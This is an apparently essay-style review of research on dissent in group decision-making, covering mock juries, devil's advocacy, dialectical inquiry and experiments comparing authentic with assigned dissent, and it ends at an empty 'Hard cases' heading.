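In juries, the majority on the first ballot usually prevails, so any benefit from dissent has to come mostly through the discussion. Cohen and Berryessa (2026), in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, ran seven mock juries over Zoom, each with five students and a confederate. The defendant was accused of failing to report suspected child abuse. The students first chose a verdict in private, and 29 of the 35 chose guilty. When the jury met, the confederate gave her verdict last. If the other five all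 agreed, she voted the other way and argued for that verdict.

All 34 students who answered the final survey chose guilty, including the six who had begun with not guilty. Those six sat in five different juries, but a student dissented openly in the first round of only one. So in at least four juries, a student who had privately chosen not guilty had already joined the others before the confederate spoke. The confederate then argued for not guilty, but none of these students went back to it.

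The design is too weak to treat this as a striking failure for a late ally. Cohen and Berryessa did not assign dissent at random, since the confederate dissented only when the others agreed. The students heard the case read aloud again before they deliberated, so some may have changed their minds because of the evidence, and nobody knows which verdict was right. The confederate was also free to give in after arguing her side, and deliberation in these six juries took 6 to 12 minutes. The one jury with a real dissenter took 16 minutes, but one jury is not enough to show that real dissent lengthens deliberation.

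## Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry as decision procedures

A dissenter who relies on persistence alone may give in before anyone else has reconsidered. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry avoid this problem by requiring the group to complete a stage of criticism before it decides.

### How to run each procedure

A manager could run devil's advocacy in five steps. The steps follow the stages that Chanin and Shapiro (1982) set for teams of business students in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, except for the repeated rounds of criticism, which come from a similar method in Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005).

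1. Ask one person or subgroup to write a plan that lists its recommendations, the facts behind them and the assumptions it makes.
2. Have the planners present it to the rest of the group.
3. Ask someone else, the devil's advocate, to attack the plan. The advocate looks for doubtful assumptions, missing facts and ways the plan could fail, and does not have to suggest anything better.
4. Send the planners away to answer the criticism and revise the plan. Repeat the presentation and the attack until the group is ready to accept the plan or drop it.
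5. Settle the final decision as a group.

Dialectical inquiry takes more work. The steps below simplify a version that the management researchers Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff developed in the late 1970s. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes that version in detail.

1. Ask one subgroup to write a plan, again listing its facts and assumptions.
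2. Give a second subgroup the same facts. Ask it to reverse the plan's main assumptions and check whether the facts could support the reversed versions.
3. Have the second subgroup write the best counterplan it can on those reversed assumptions.
4. Hold a debate in which each side explains to the whole group how it reads the facts. Neither side has to win.
5. Draw up a list of assumptions that everyone can accept, and rate each one for how important it is and how certain.
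6. Write a final plan from that list. It may borrow from both plans or resemble neither.

The Harvard book gives the example of an office furniture maker that wants to improve the quality of its products. One group assumes that outdated machines are causing the faults and proposes buying computer-controlled equipment. The group's main evidence might be that most of the faulty desks come from the oldest production line.

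Under devil's advocacy, the critic might point out that the oldest line also makes the most complicated desks, so the machines may not be to blame. She might add that nobody has asked how long staff would need to learn the new equipment, or what would happen if sales fell before it had paid for itself. The planners go back to the inspection records and compare similar desks from different lines. They return with a smaller, safer proposal that still involves buying equipment. The company would replace one machine, then count the faults for three months before buying any more.

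Under dialectical inquiry, a second group starts from the opposite assumption, that the machines are good enough. It notices that the company puts its newest workers on the oldest line, and it proposes better training and a slower pace. The same fact supports both plans. During the debate, the two groups find that they disagree about whether experienced workers would also make faulty desks on the old machines. The company could test this by swapping some workers for a week. The final plan might be to try the swap, start the training and put off the purchase.

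A good devil's advocate could also have thought of training, but would not have had to work out the details. Dialectical inquiry, however, can keep a group from considering any plans beyond the two being debated, when the real trouble might be poor timber from a supplier. The philosopher C. West Churchman, whose work inspired the method, saw this danger, and Simko quotes him asking how one of the many possible plans came to play such a dominating role.

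### Mason, Mitroff and their critics

*A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) introduced dialectical inquiry to business planning. Mason thought a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and should also suggest better ones. Devil's advocacy can expose assumptions, but it may not suggest better ones if the advocate offers no alternative. Mason's method drew on Churchman's reading of the German philosopher Hegel. In the usual summary of Hegel's dialectic, an idea meets its opposite, and the conflict between them produces a third idea that keeps the merits of both. Mason turned these into the plan, the counterplan and the final decision.

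Mason tried the method at RMK Abrasives. According to Simko, its top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how the business worked, and they had to decide before they could test either view. Mason presented both sides himself. He took a typical set of the company's operating figures and showed that every item could support either plan, so the executives had really been arguing about their assumptions. They then wrote a new plan.

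The two camps at RMK sincerely disagreed before Mason arrived, and he only organised their disagreement. A manager who tells a subgroup to oppose a plan it likes is assigning dissent. So even if the method worked well at RMK, that is weak evidence that an assigned counterplan would have helped as much.

Mitroff became the method's other main advocate. *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* (1971) restated it using probability theory, on the principle that people understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it. Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, recommended it for "ill-structured" problems, where it isn't clear what the problem is. If a company is losing customers, for instance, its managers may not know whether to blame the product, the prices or the sales staff. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979), in *Assumptional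 Analysis*, set out a procedure for uncovering and challenging assumptions about such problems.

The evidence for dialectical inquiry came from companies that tried it. At a company that Mason and Mitroff called "Majestic Metals" to disguise its identity, executives debated their assumptions within groups and then between groups. Mason and Mitroff concluded that this gave the executives a broader understanding on which to base their decision. But these field studies did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other method. Mason and Mitroff also said that their studies often began when a company had become disillusioned with its usual planning methods, so its executives might have welcomed almost any new approach.

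Richard Cosier was the most persistent critic of dialectical inquiry. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, pointed out that people in the field studies had generally liked the method, but that nobody had shown it led to better plans or results. Mitroff and Mason replied that planning mostly could not be studied through controlled experiments and that Cosier's experiments had not carried out the method properly. Cosier (1981), in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*, insisted that the field needed such experiments and accused the method's supporters of refusing to accept unfavourable evidence. In the same exchange, he asked where medicine would be if it dismissed all research that did not use real subjects in real settings.

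Mitroff replied in 1982 that dialectical inquiry was a way for people with a stake in a decision to discover new options, and that experiments were better suited to choosing among existing ones. This describes the method's purpose fairly, but the method can still be tested, because researchers can count and judge new options. Mitroff and Mason's complaints about how Cosier ran the tests were stronger.

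### Tests without a debate

In most of the early experiments, each participant worked alone and read some advice. The usual control was the "expert" approach, in which participants received a single plan. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) describes this approach as basing strategic decisions on analyses and proposals from staff experts. The devil's advocacy group received the same kind of plan with a critique, and the dialectical group received a plan and a counterplan. The experiments therefore tested whether adding a critique or counterplan improved on a single expert's advice.

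In one of Cosier's studies, 108 business undergraduates ran an imaginary shop that sold two products. Over eight rounds they decided on prices, advertising, sales promotion and the mix of products. After the second round, some students got a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counterplan, some a plan alone and some no advice. The researchers ran the exercise in three simulated markets. According to Simko, students with the critique made higher profits than those with the counterplan or the plan alone in all three markets, and higher profits than those with no advice in two of the three.

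Other experiments used prediction tasks, in which people estimate a number from several clues that are only partly reliable. Cosier and Charles Schwenk had 96 undergraduates predict a company's price-to-earnings ratio from three other financial ratios. They argued that a counterplan pushes people to choose between two contradictory forecasts, while a critique leads them to check the expert's assumptions against the data. But in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance*, Cosier (1980) found no overall difference between the two procedures, although the type of decision seemed to affect how well dialectical inquiry worked.

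Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, randomly assigned 32 professional planners from the charity United Way of America to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions, and had them all write a report on the same case. The reports from the dialectical condition were generally worse, and the judges thought them too reluctant to take risks. But the planners received the materials by post and worked alone, so they never heard anyone defend either plan. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the debate that Mason and Mitroff considered essential.

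In 1982 Schwenk gave some people both a critique and a counterplan. They made better predictions than people given a counterplan alone or a single plan, as did people given only a critique. The critique therefore seems to have been the useful part. Chanin and Shapiro objected that a proper dialectical debate already includes criticism of both plans, and that Schwenk's combination was therefore not new.

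In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people saw the materials in the prediction tasks affected the results. They concluded that this raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had tested the two procedures.

Schwenk then combined the results of many studies in two meta-analyses. *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) found neither procedure better than the other. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) also compared each procedure with the expert approach, which uses an expert's plan alone. Devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry did not on ill-structured tasks. Again, neither procedure was better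 than the other.

These results can all be true if dialectical inquiry falls between the other two, too close to either for the studies to tell them apart. The finding about ill-structured tasks is awkward for Mitroff, who had recommended dialectical inquiry for those problems. Pooling can't fix the weaknesses of the original experiments, and many of those available to Schwenk had asked people to read a counterplan without debating it.

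### Groups that argued in person

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan ran a fairer test in 1986. They had groups of MBA students work on a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. In this research, consensus means members discuss the problem until they can all accept a decision, with nobody assigned to criticise it. Judges who taught or researched management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

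Both procedures led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry, which Mason had designed to improve assumptions, also produced better ones than devil's advocacy did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more fully and were more eager to keep working together.

Schweiger and Sandberg used the same design to compare each group's work with what its members could do individually. Groups using either procedure produced better recommendations and assumptions than both their average member and their best member. Consensus groups did not reliably outperform either. Beating the best member is a demanding test, and it matters because a company could save time by asking its best planner to decide alone.

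In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied middle managers who were advancing quickly in their careers and gave them practice with the procedures. Groups using either kind of structured conflict again made better decisions than consensus groups. Their members said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they accepted the decisions less. The two structured procedures did not differ, whereas dialectical inquiry had shown an advantage in 1986. Practice improved decisions and members' reactions and shortened the meetings, but it did so for all three approaches, including consensus, so these gains don't show that practice would close the gap in acceptance.

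The difference in acceptance matters because somebody has to carry out the decision. A slightly weaker plan that everyone supports could do better than a stronger one that half the team resents. The experiments didn't test this, because the groups only made recommendations and never carried them out. Simko adds that a student's wish to keep working with a group may reflect the course or a liking for a classmate more than the procedure.

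Later research did not always find that debate made groups unhappier. Priem et al. (1995), in *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, gave a realistic management problem to 19 groups using dialectical inquiry and 19 using consensus. Members of the dialectical groups agreed more about the final decision, accepted it more and were more satisfied with their group. Priem and colleagues had predicted this because they thought that people who have aired their disagreements would be more committed to the eventual choice. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why members of the groups that Schweiger and colleagues studied, who had also aired disagreements, felt the opposite. Because the results conflict, a manager can't be sure whether a structured debate will damage morale.

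Dialectical inquiry's advantage in producing good assumptions is also in doubt. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two procedures in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. The study also classified participants by cognitive complexity, roughly how readily they see a problem from several sides. When all members of a devil's advocacy group scored low on this, the group made worse recommendations than the others and its members took part less equally. Every group used one of the two procedures, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than ordinary discussion.

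### Teams free to choose their own method

Consensus may be a poor stand-in for the way people normally run meetings, since it makes agreement the goal. Chanin and Shapiro let their control teams work however they liked. They divided 200 final-year business students at Baruch College in New York into 51 teams, each running a company in a computer game. The teams made one decision a week for 12 weeks, with each week representing a quarter of a year. In the dialectical teams, three "vice presidents" each prepared a different plan from the same data, and the team debated all three before agreeing on one. This reduces the risk that two opposing plans will keep a team from considering others.

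The dialectical teams made more than twice the control teams' average profit of $438,000, and the devil's advocacy teams averaged $808,000. Average return on investment was 14.36 percent for the dialectical teams and 12.2 percent for the control teams. Differences between the dialectical and devil's advocacy teams were less consistent. In interviews afterwards, students who had used either procedure reported more satisfaction than the control students, who had no set method. People may find structured conflict more satisfying than having no method but less satisfying than working amicably toward agreement.

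Chanin and Shapiro assigned two whole classes to each method, so differences between classes could have affected the results. They also gave the experimental teams a formal structure of departments and the control teams a looser one, so some of the extra profit may have come from a clearer division of labour rather than from dissent.

Simko used a business game to compare dialectical inquiry with consensus among undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Dialectical inquiry and "dialectical exchange", a variation that changed how the groups argued, both did better overall than consensus. The two performed about equally well, but groups using the variation reported much less conflict. If this holds up elsewhere, groups may be able to get much of the benefit of opposing plans without a fierce argument. Because Simko invented the variation, someone else needs to test it.

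A debate also has to end in a decision that draws on what both sides said. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues reported an experiment with 12 groups in each of four conditions. They found that dissent helped groups tell different views apart, but combining those views depended on a separate technique, in which members stopped at each stage to review what they had said. The list of shared assumptions in dialectical inquiry serves a similar purpose, whereas devil's advocacy leaves the combining to whoever revises the plan.

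### Groups that met through computers

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared groups that met face to face with groups that typed their discussions on computers. Each group worked on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Devil's advocacy groups considered more options and chose a better recommendation than the others, whether they met in person or by computer. Groups using computers considered more options than groups meeting in person and were more satisfied with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

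*Group strategic decision making*, by Jerry Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues, compared dialectical inquiry with a consensus control in groups whose members contributed at different times. The dialectical inquiry groups made no better decisions than the consensus groups and needed more meeting time. Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) also found no difference in effectiveness. Members of the dialectical groups thought they had examined the problem in more depth, but members of the consensus groups accepted their decisions more and were more willing to work together again.

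These experiments differed from Valacich and Schwenk's in two ways, and it's hard to say which mattered. Fjermestad's control groups were already discussing the problem and looking for a decision they could all support, which may be harder to beat than one expert's plan. He also tested only dialectical inquiry, which Valacich and Schwenk had found weaker than devil's advocacy. People may also argue less effectively when replies arrive hours apart. The results do show that a group can feel it has thought harder about a problem without making a better decision.

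### Companies and laboratories

In *Agreement and Thinking Alike*, Cosier and Schwenk (1990) advised managers to build structured conflict into important decisions through either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. They thought large firms in uncertain conditions had the most to gain. Later reviewers have been more cautious. Collins, who cites Katzenstein's 1996 paper on structured debate, says that devil's advocacy can improve a group's performance but that its effect depends heavily on the situation. He adds that researchers have done less work in real organisations than in the laboratory.

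Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's and found that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. He also found that the results depended on whether people took an active part in the debate or only read the material.

The kind of disagreement could explain some of this difference. Mason's executives defended positions they held, while a student who writes a counterplan may just be completing an exercise. Real disagreement may also make an assigned critic more effective. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that devil's advocacy made groups less likely to persist with a losing investment when their members began with different preferences. The standard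 of proof also differs, since a field study can count as a success if the executives say they found it useful, whereas an experiment has to show better work than a control group's.

Many of the experiments also gave everyone the same case to read, so they couldn't test whether a procedure brings out facts that only one member knows. Real managers have to find out which facts they need and who has them. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged that their own work had this limitation.

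Fjermestad thinks that the experiments leave out leaders, who played a clear part in the field studies. This could make the procedures look better or worse than they would in a company. An executive who wants a real debate can insist that the planners answer their critics, while a student group has no one with that authority. But Simko points out that managers may argue half-heartedly against a plan if they suspect that top management likes it. A chief executive who announces a preferred plan and then appoints a devil's advocate is asking a subordinate to contradict the boss in public. The experiments used an expert's written plan or groups of students seeking consensus, and neither reproduces that situation, so they don't show whether the appointment would do any good.

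## Experiments comparing real dissenters with assigned devil's advocates

Most studies of devil's advocacy compared it with an expert's plan or a search for consensus, not with the alternative Nemeth prefers, a colleague who objects because she really disagrees. Between 2001 and 2009, two research teams published four experiments that compared real dissent with assigned dissent.

### The same argument from two kinds of critic

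Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years when three graduate students at Berkeley became interested in the subject in 1998. She published the resulting study with Connell, Rogers and Brown in 2001, and describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and could communicate only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands in steps of $75,000, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Nemeth's team knew from trying the case out beforehand that people would want a low award, and everyone in the experiment chose a band below $150,000.

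Each participant then read messages that appeared to come from the other three, but the researchers had written all of them in advance. On the first ballot, two of the others agreed with the participant. The remaining member, whom Nemeth calls person B, did one of three things:

- B agreed with everyone else, so nobody dissented.
- B argued for a high award as a sincere opinion.
- B argued for a high award in the same words, but because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

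After the discussion, each participant listed her thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases of the case or of somebody's message, and noted whether her thoughts favoured her own position or covered both sides. For example, if B had typed that the victim would be in pain for years, a participant who wrote that down would be paraphrasing. If she wrote that the pain might also stop the victim from changing jobs, that would be her own thought, and it would favour a higher award.

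In general, people who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Compared with them, people who faced the devil's advocate were less balanced and listed more thoughts supporting their own position. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, describe this as cognitive bolstering, or producing further reasons for a view one already holds.

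Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate seems to do the reverse of what people want from one. That goes further than the comparison she reports, which is between two kinds of critic. If people who heard no dissent were just as one-sided, the advocate did neither good nor harm, and her article gives no figures on the direction of those people's thoughts. It also doesn't say whether anyone changed their award, and nobody knows what the right award was. The finding is about what individuals thought after reading a script, so it is fairly weak evidence of how committees decide.

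### An advocate who believes the case

In the first experiment, participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, so they may have assumed that B was arguing for something B didn't believe. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this by varying what participants knew about the critic's own opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds of typed messages. In each group the critic was a confederate, who typed the same comments from the same script but played one of four parts:

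- An authentic dissenter argued for her own view, and nobody had asked her to.
- One devil's advocate kept her own view unknown.
- A second devil's advocate was known to agree with the majority, so she was arguing against her own opinion.
- A third devil's advocate was known to believe the case the experimenter had asked her to argue.

Participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality. People who had faced the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the three advocates. The advocates' real opinions made no difference on any measure, although Nemeth writes that almost everyone had expected them to matter.

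The comparison between the authentic dissenter and the third advocate is the most useful, because participants knew that both women believed what they were typing, and both typed the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to do it. The results therefore can't be explained entirely by listeners giving less weight to an objection the speaker may not believe. In her interview with Schlitz, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. In this experiment, both critics were following a script, so nobody could have talked either of them out of her position. The difference must have come from what participants assumed about each critic.

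The experimenter's request may also have given participants an easy way to explain the advocate's persistence. When Gabriel Mugny warned his participants about optical illusions, they could explain the minority's persistence in a similar way, and the minority had no influence on them. Nemeth and her co-authors did not test this explanation.

There are two reasons for caution about the result. First, the lack of any difference between the three advocates is weaker evidence than the gap between them and the authentic dissenter, since a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect. Second, Nemeth measured creativity by combining the number of solutions with their quality, so a person who lists more solutions may score higher even if her ideas are no better than anyone else's.

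### Managers who really disagreed

Nemeth's sincere dissenters were scripted too, although participants didn't know it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, instead used people who held different opinions before they met. Their participants were 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. The researchers found out which option each person preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy, so the experiment could compare groups with no dissent, only assigned dissent, only real dissent, or both.

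The researchers measured how one-sidedly each group looked for information. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) explains the method. A group makes a preliminary decision, such as whether to invest in country A or country B. The researchers then offer it more material, such as expert assessments. Each item has a one-sentence summary that shows whether it supports the group's decision, and the group chooses which items its members will read. A group that picks four items that support its decision and one that doesn't has a confirmation bias, a preference for information that agrees with what one already thinks.

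Like-minded groups usually show a fairly strong bias toward information that supports their decision. Kerschreiter and colleagues asked 44 groups of trainee sergeants whether Germany should replace conscription with a professional army, then offered them five articles on each side. On average, groups requested 2.34 supporting articles and 0.86 opposing ones. Talking to people who agree seems to make the bias worse. In an earlier experiment by Schulz-Hardt and others, like-minded groups searched more one-sidedly than their members' individual choices would have predicted, while groups with mixed opinions searched less one-sidedly.

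Real differences of preference did more than devil's advocacy to prevent the bias among the 201 employees and managers. *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001) reports that devil's advocacy reduced the bias, but by less than real disagreement did. The chapter summarises Frey and Schulz-Hardt's own research with groups of two to seven people and may well draw on the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. They also found a stronger bias in groups with directive leaders, which fits Esser's conclusion that such leaders narrow a group's discussion.

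People who really disagree bring different reasons as well as sincerity. In a mixed group, the lone dissenter had presumably thought of some arguments for the other option, while in a like-minded group the devil's advocate had to invent arguments against her own choice. This experiment therefore can't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of better arguments. Nemeth's experiments can, because her critics all used the same script, but her dissenters didn't really disagree with anyone. Real dissent did better in both designs, which is reassuring because each makes up for the other's main weakness.

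### Why confidence matters

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey identified lower confidence as an important reason why real disagreement makes a group's search for information more balanced. Members who have all independently chosen the same option have good reason to feel sure of it, but if one of them has chosen differently, the others feel less certain and become more willing to read arguments against their choice.

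Kerschreiter and colleagues later manipulated confidence directly in an experiment with 99 students. All the groups were like-minded, and none had a devil's advocate. Before deciding whether German students should spend a year less in college, some students wrote down why they were especially well qualified to judge, and others why they would find it hard. Each group made a preliminary decision and rated its certainty out of 10. The average was 8.69 for groups whose members had written about their qualifications and 7.38 for the others. The researchers then told some groups to expect to write an essay justifying their decision, and others to expect a written debate in which they would have to answer counterarguments.

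The table shows how many more supporting than opposing articles the groups asked for, on average. Zero means a balanced search.

| | Expected to justify the decision | Expected to answer counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident groups | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Moderately confident groups | 2.13 | −0.25 |

Only the moderately confident groups that expected a debate searched evenly for supporting and opposing articles. The very confident groups preferred supporting articles even when opposing ones would have prepared them better for the debate. Moderate confidence wasn't enough unless groups also had a use for the opposing articles, since moderately confident groups that expected to write an essay were almost as biased as the very confident ones.

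Facing a devil's advocate is somewhat like expecting a debate. If the comparison holds, an appointed critic could get a slightly unsure group to study the other side, but might make little difference to a group with no doubts. That would help to explain why devil's advocacy did less than real disagreement, which lowers the group's confidence as well as giving it something to answer. But this is a guess from an experiment with only eight groups in each condition. Groups with no doubts may be common, since half the groups of sergeants gave their decision the highest possible rating for certainty.

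### Giving up on a losing investment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. A company might spend two million dollars on a product that isn't selling and then another million advertising it, partly because stopping would mean admitting that the first two million was wasted.

Greitemeyer and colleagues, including Schulz-Hardt and Frey, tested whether dissent would help groups stop backing a choice they had already made. They asked each participant how to divide money between two alternatives, and used the answers to form like-minded or mixed groups of three. In some groups one member played devil's advocate, while the other groups discussed the problem without a set structure. Each group then made several decisions in succession, so the researchers could see whether it kept backing the same choice.

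Escalation fell in the mixed groups that used a devil's advocate. The researchers reported the reduction for that combination, so neither real disagreement nor an appointed critic seems to have been enough alone. This is a little surprising, because real disagreement clearly helped in the earlier experiment. The difference between the tasks may explain it. Asking to read an opposing article takes a group almost no effort, whereas moving its money means accepting that it chose badly. A lone dissenter may also give up after losing the first argument, while an appointed critic has to raise the problem again at the next decision. Mason did something similar at RMK Abrasives, where he gave structure to a disagreement that the executives already had.

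Reducing escalation doesn't always improve a group's decisions. The money already spent is gone whatever the group decides, so the group should keep investing if the next dollar is likely to earn more in that project than elsewhere. A group that gives up after every loss will abandon some projects that would have recovered. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational. Their experiment shows that dissent can reduce escalation, which helps only if the groups were escalating too much to begin with.

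### Worse than real dissent, better than none

Older studies had results much more favorable to devil's advocates. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, for example, found that they generally led to better decisions than an expert's plan alone.

These findings don't contradict the newer ones, because the older studies compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had no critic, while the newer studies compared them with groups in which a member really objected. An appointed critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a real dissenter. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found this order when they measured how groups look for information.

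The two sets of experiments also tested different effects of having a critic. In most of the older ones, the devil's advocate supplied a critique that the comparison group never saw, so any improvement came largely from the extra arguments. Nemeth gave her sincere and assigned critics the same arguments, so she measured only what sincerity adds. An argument can be useful even when someone was assigned to make it. For example, if an appointed critic points out that the company's main supplier is about to go bankrupt, the team should look for another supplier.

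Another difference is that planners in the full procedure have to answer the advocate's criticism and revise their plan, whereas Nemeth's participants wrote down their thoughts or listed solutions. Planners who are answering a critic will naturally think of more reasons for their plan, but they may also find a part they can't defend and change it. A list of their thoughts partway through might look like bolstering even if the final plan was better. None of the four experiments tested this possibility.

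Nemeth writes that none of her devil's advocates made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions. If she means compared with having no critic, an advocate may help people judge a plan without helping them think of new ones. But Valacich and Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more options than groups with only an expert's plan. Their groups decided on a business case together, while Nemeth's participants listed solutions individually. Either that difference or the choice of comparison could explain the conflict.

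If everyone in a meeting really agrees, an appointed critic is probably better than none. If two people have doubts, the manager would do better to hear from them first and could then also appoint a critic, as Greitemeyer and colleagues did with their mixed groups. The manager can also choose people who disagree. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives rather than appointing artificial dissenters. Their differences need to concern the decision itself; Kerschreiter and colleagues note that groups that include both men and women also search for information in a biased way.

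### Limits of the four experiments

There are only four experiments, and they aren't independent of one another. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers worked on both of the first two, and Schulz-Hardt and Frey worked on both of the others. The samples are also smaller than they look. Group members who have just talked to one another don't give independent answers, so each group counts as one observation. The 201 employees and managers made up 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations.

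Nemeth's participants only read typed messages, so they couldn't hear whether B sounded convinced. A sincere dissenter in the same room might be more persuasive or more irritating than one on a screen.

Scripts probably make assigned devil's advocates look more effective than they usually are, though, because they require them to argue as hard as sincere dissenters. According to the Business Standard extract, a devil's advocate has little to gain from challenging the group with zeal, and so often doesn't. Assigned critics can also feel bad about the role. Jamieson, a researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?*, says that people given the role frequently ended up apologising, and that they later overcompensate towards the people they had to criticise. The gap between real and assigned dissent could therefore be wider in an office than in Nemeth's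 laboratory.

According to the same extract, devil's advocacy works only if the dissenter means what she says. In Nemeth's second experiment, the advocate who was known to mean it did no better than the other advocates. Both could be right, because the extract is about how hard people argue, and the experiment's script kept that constant. A sincere advocate might still do better in a meeting where she has to find her own words.

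None of the four experiments directly shows that groups made better decisions, which is their most serious limitation. They measured thoughts, solutions, choices of reading material and persistence with an investment. Kerschreiter and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure accuracy with their task, since there is no agreed answer on whether Germany needed a professional army. Their groups never read the articles they asked for, because the experiment ended once they handed in their requests.

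There is better evidence that real dissent improves decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*) studied how differences in members' preferences affected decision quality in 135 groups of three. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite another experiment, by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions if their members had disagreed beforehand. These studies support real disagreement over agreement, but they don't show how much of the benefit an appointed critic could have provided.

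### Whether anyone has repeated them

No other researchers seem to have published a direct replication of any of the four experiments using the same procedure and measures. The experiment with employees and managers partly confirms Nemeth's, since it also found real dissent more effective than assigned dissent, but it used a different task and measure. Kerschreiter and colleagues found the bias in like-minded groups again but did not test devil's advocates.

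Later work has tended to return to the older comparison between groups with and without an appointed critic. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery. In some groups, one member had the job of questioning assumptions and encouraging the others to think differently, while the control groups had no such member. The design he describes has no sincere dissenter, so it cannot test whether one would help more than an appointed critic.

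The lack of replications matters because the findings have already changed what people teach. When Nemeth presented the first experiment at a conference in Berkeley, Dorothy Leonard, a Harvard Business School professor, told her that she had recommended devil's advocates to executives for years. Leonard then put the findings into her teaching and books. Nemeth's experiments would be fairly easy to repeat, since participants only exchange typed messages and the critic's messages are scripted. A repeat would be more informative if it used a problem with a known best answer and compared every kind of critic with having no critic.

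## What makes dissent authentic

In Nemeth's second experiment, participants knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what she was arguing, and she still did no better than the others. So authentic dissent must involve something besides belief. The word "authentic" covers at least six properties, which usually occur together in everyday disagreements. When people assign dissent, pay for it or hide its source, some of these properties can be present without the others.

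### Six properties

Suppose a woman objects to a plan at a meeting. Her dissent is authentic in the fullest sense if all of these are true:

- She believes what she is saying. Her colleagues can't see this. They have to guess from her tone, her past remarks and whether she has anything to gain.
- She reached her view independently. Colleagues can check this only if the group collected everyone's opinion before the discussion, as Schulz-Hardt's team did.
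- She chose to speak. If the chairman gave her the role in front of everyone, they know that she is doing a job, but he could also have asked her privately.
- She persists when people push back, which anyone in the room can see.
- She pays a cost. Colleagues may see people mock her but not connect this with the promotion she misses a year later.
- A good argument could change her mind. Nobody can be sure of this until it happens.

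Someone assigned to dissent can show the most visible features of authentic dissent, such as enduring real hostility for an opinion. Mercer (2010) reports in *Want to spur innovation, creativity and social justice?* that in mock juries run by researchers at the University of Virginia in the 1970s, the jurors treated the student who played the dissenter so badly that the student asked for "combat pay".

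Persistence is also hard to reconcile with being open to persuasion. According to The Armidale Express' *Conflicting points of view prove crucial*, Nemeth claims that a dissenter who compromises is much less likely to make others think differently, apparently because compromising suggests that the dissent was never sincere. But sincere people also change their minds when they hear a good answer. The most useful dissenter would then be someone who is open to persuasion but hasn't yet heard a good enough argument.

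### Hard cases

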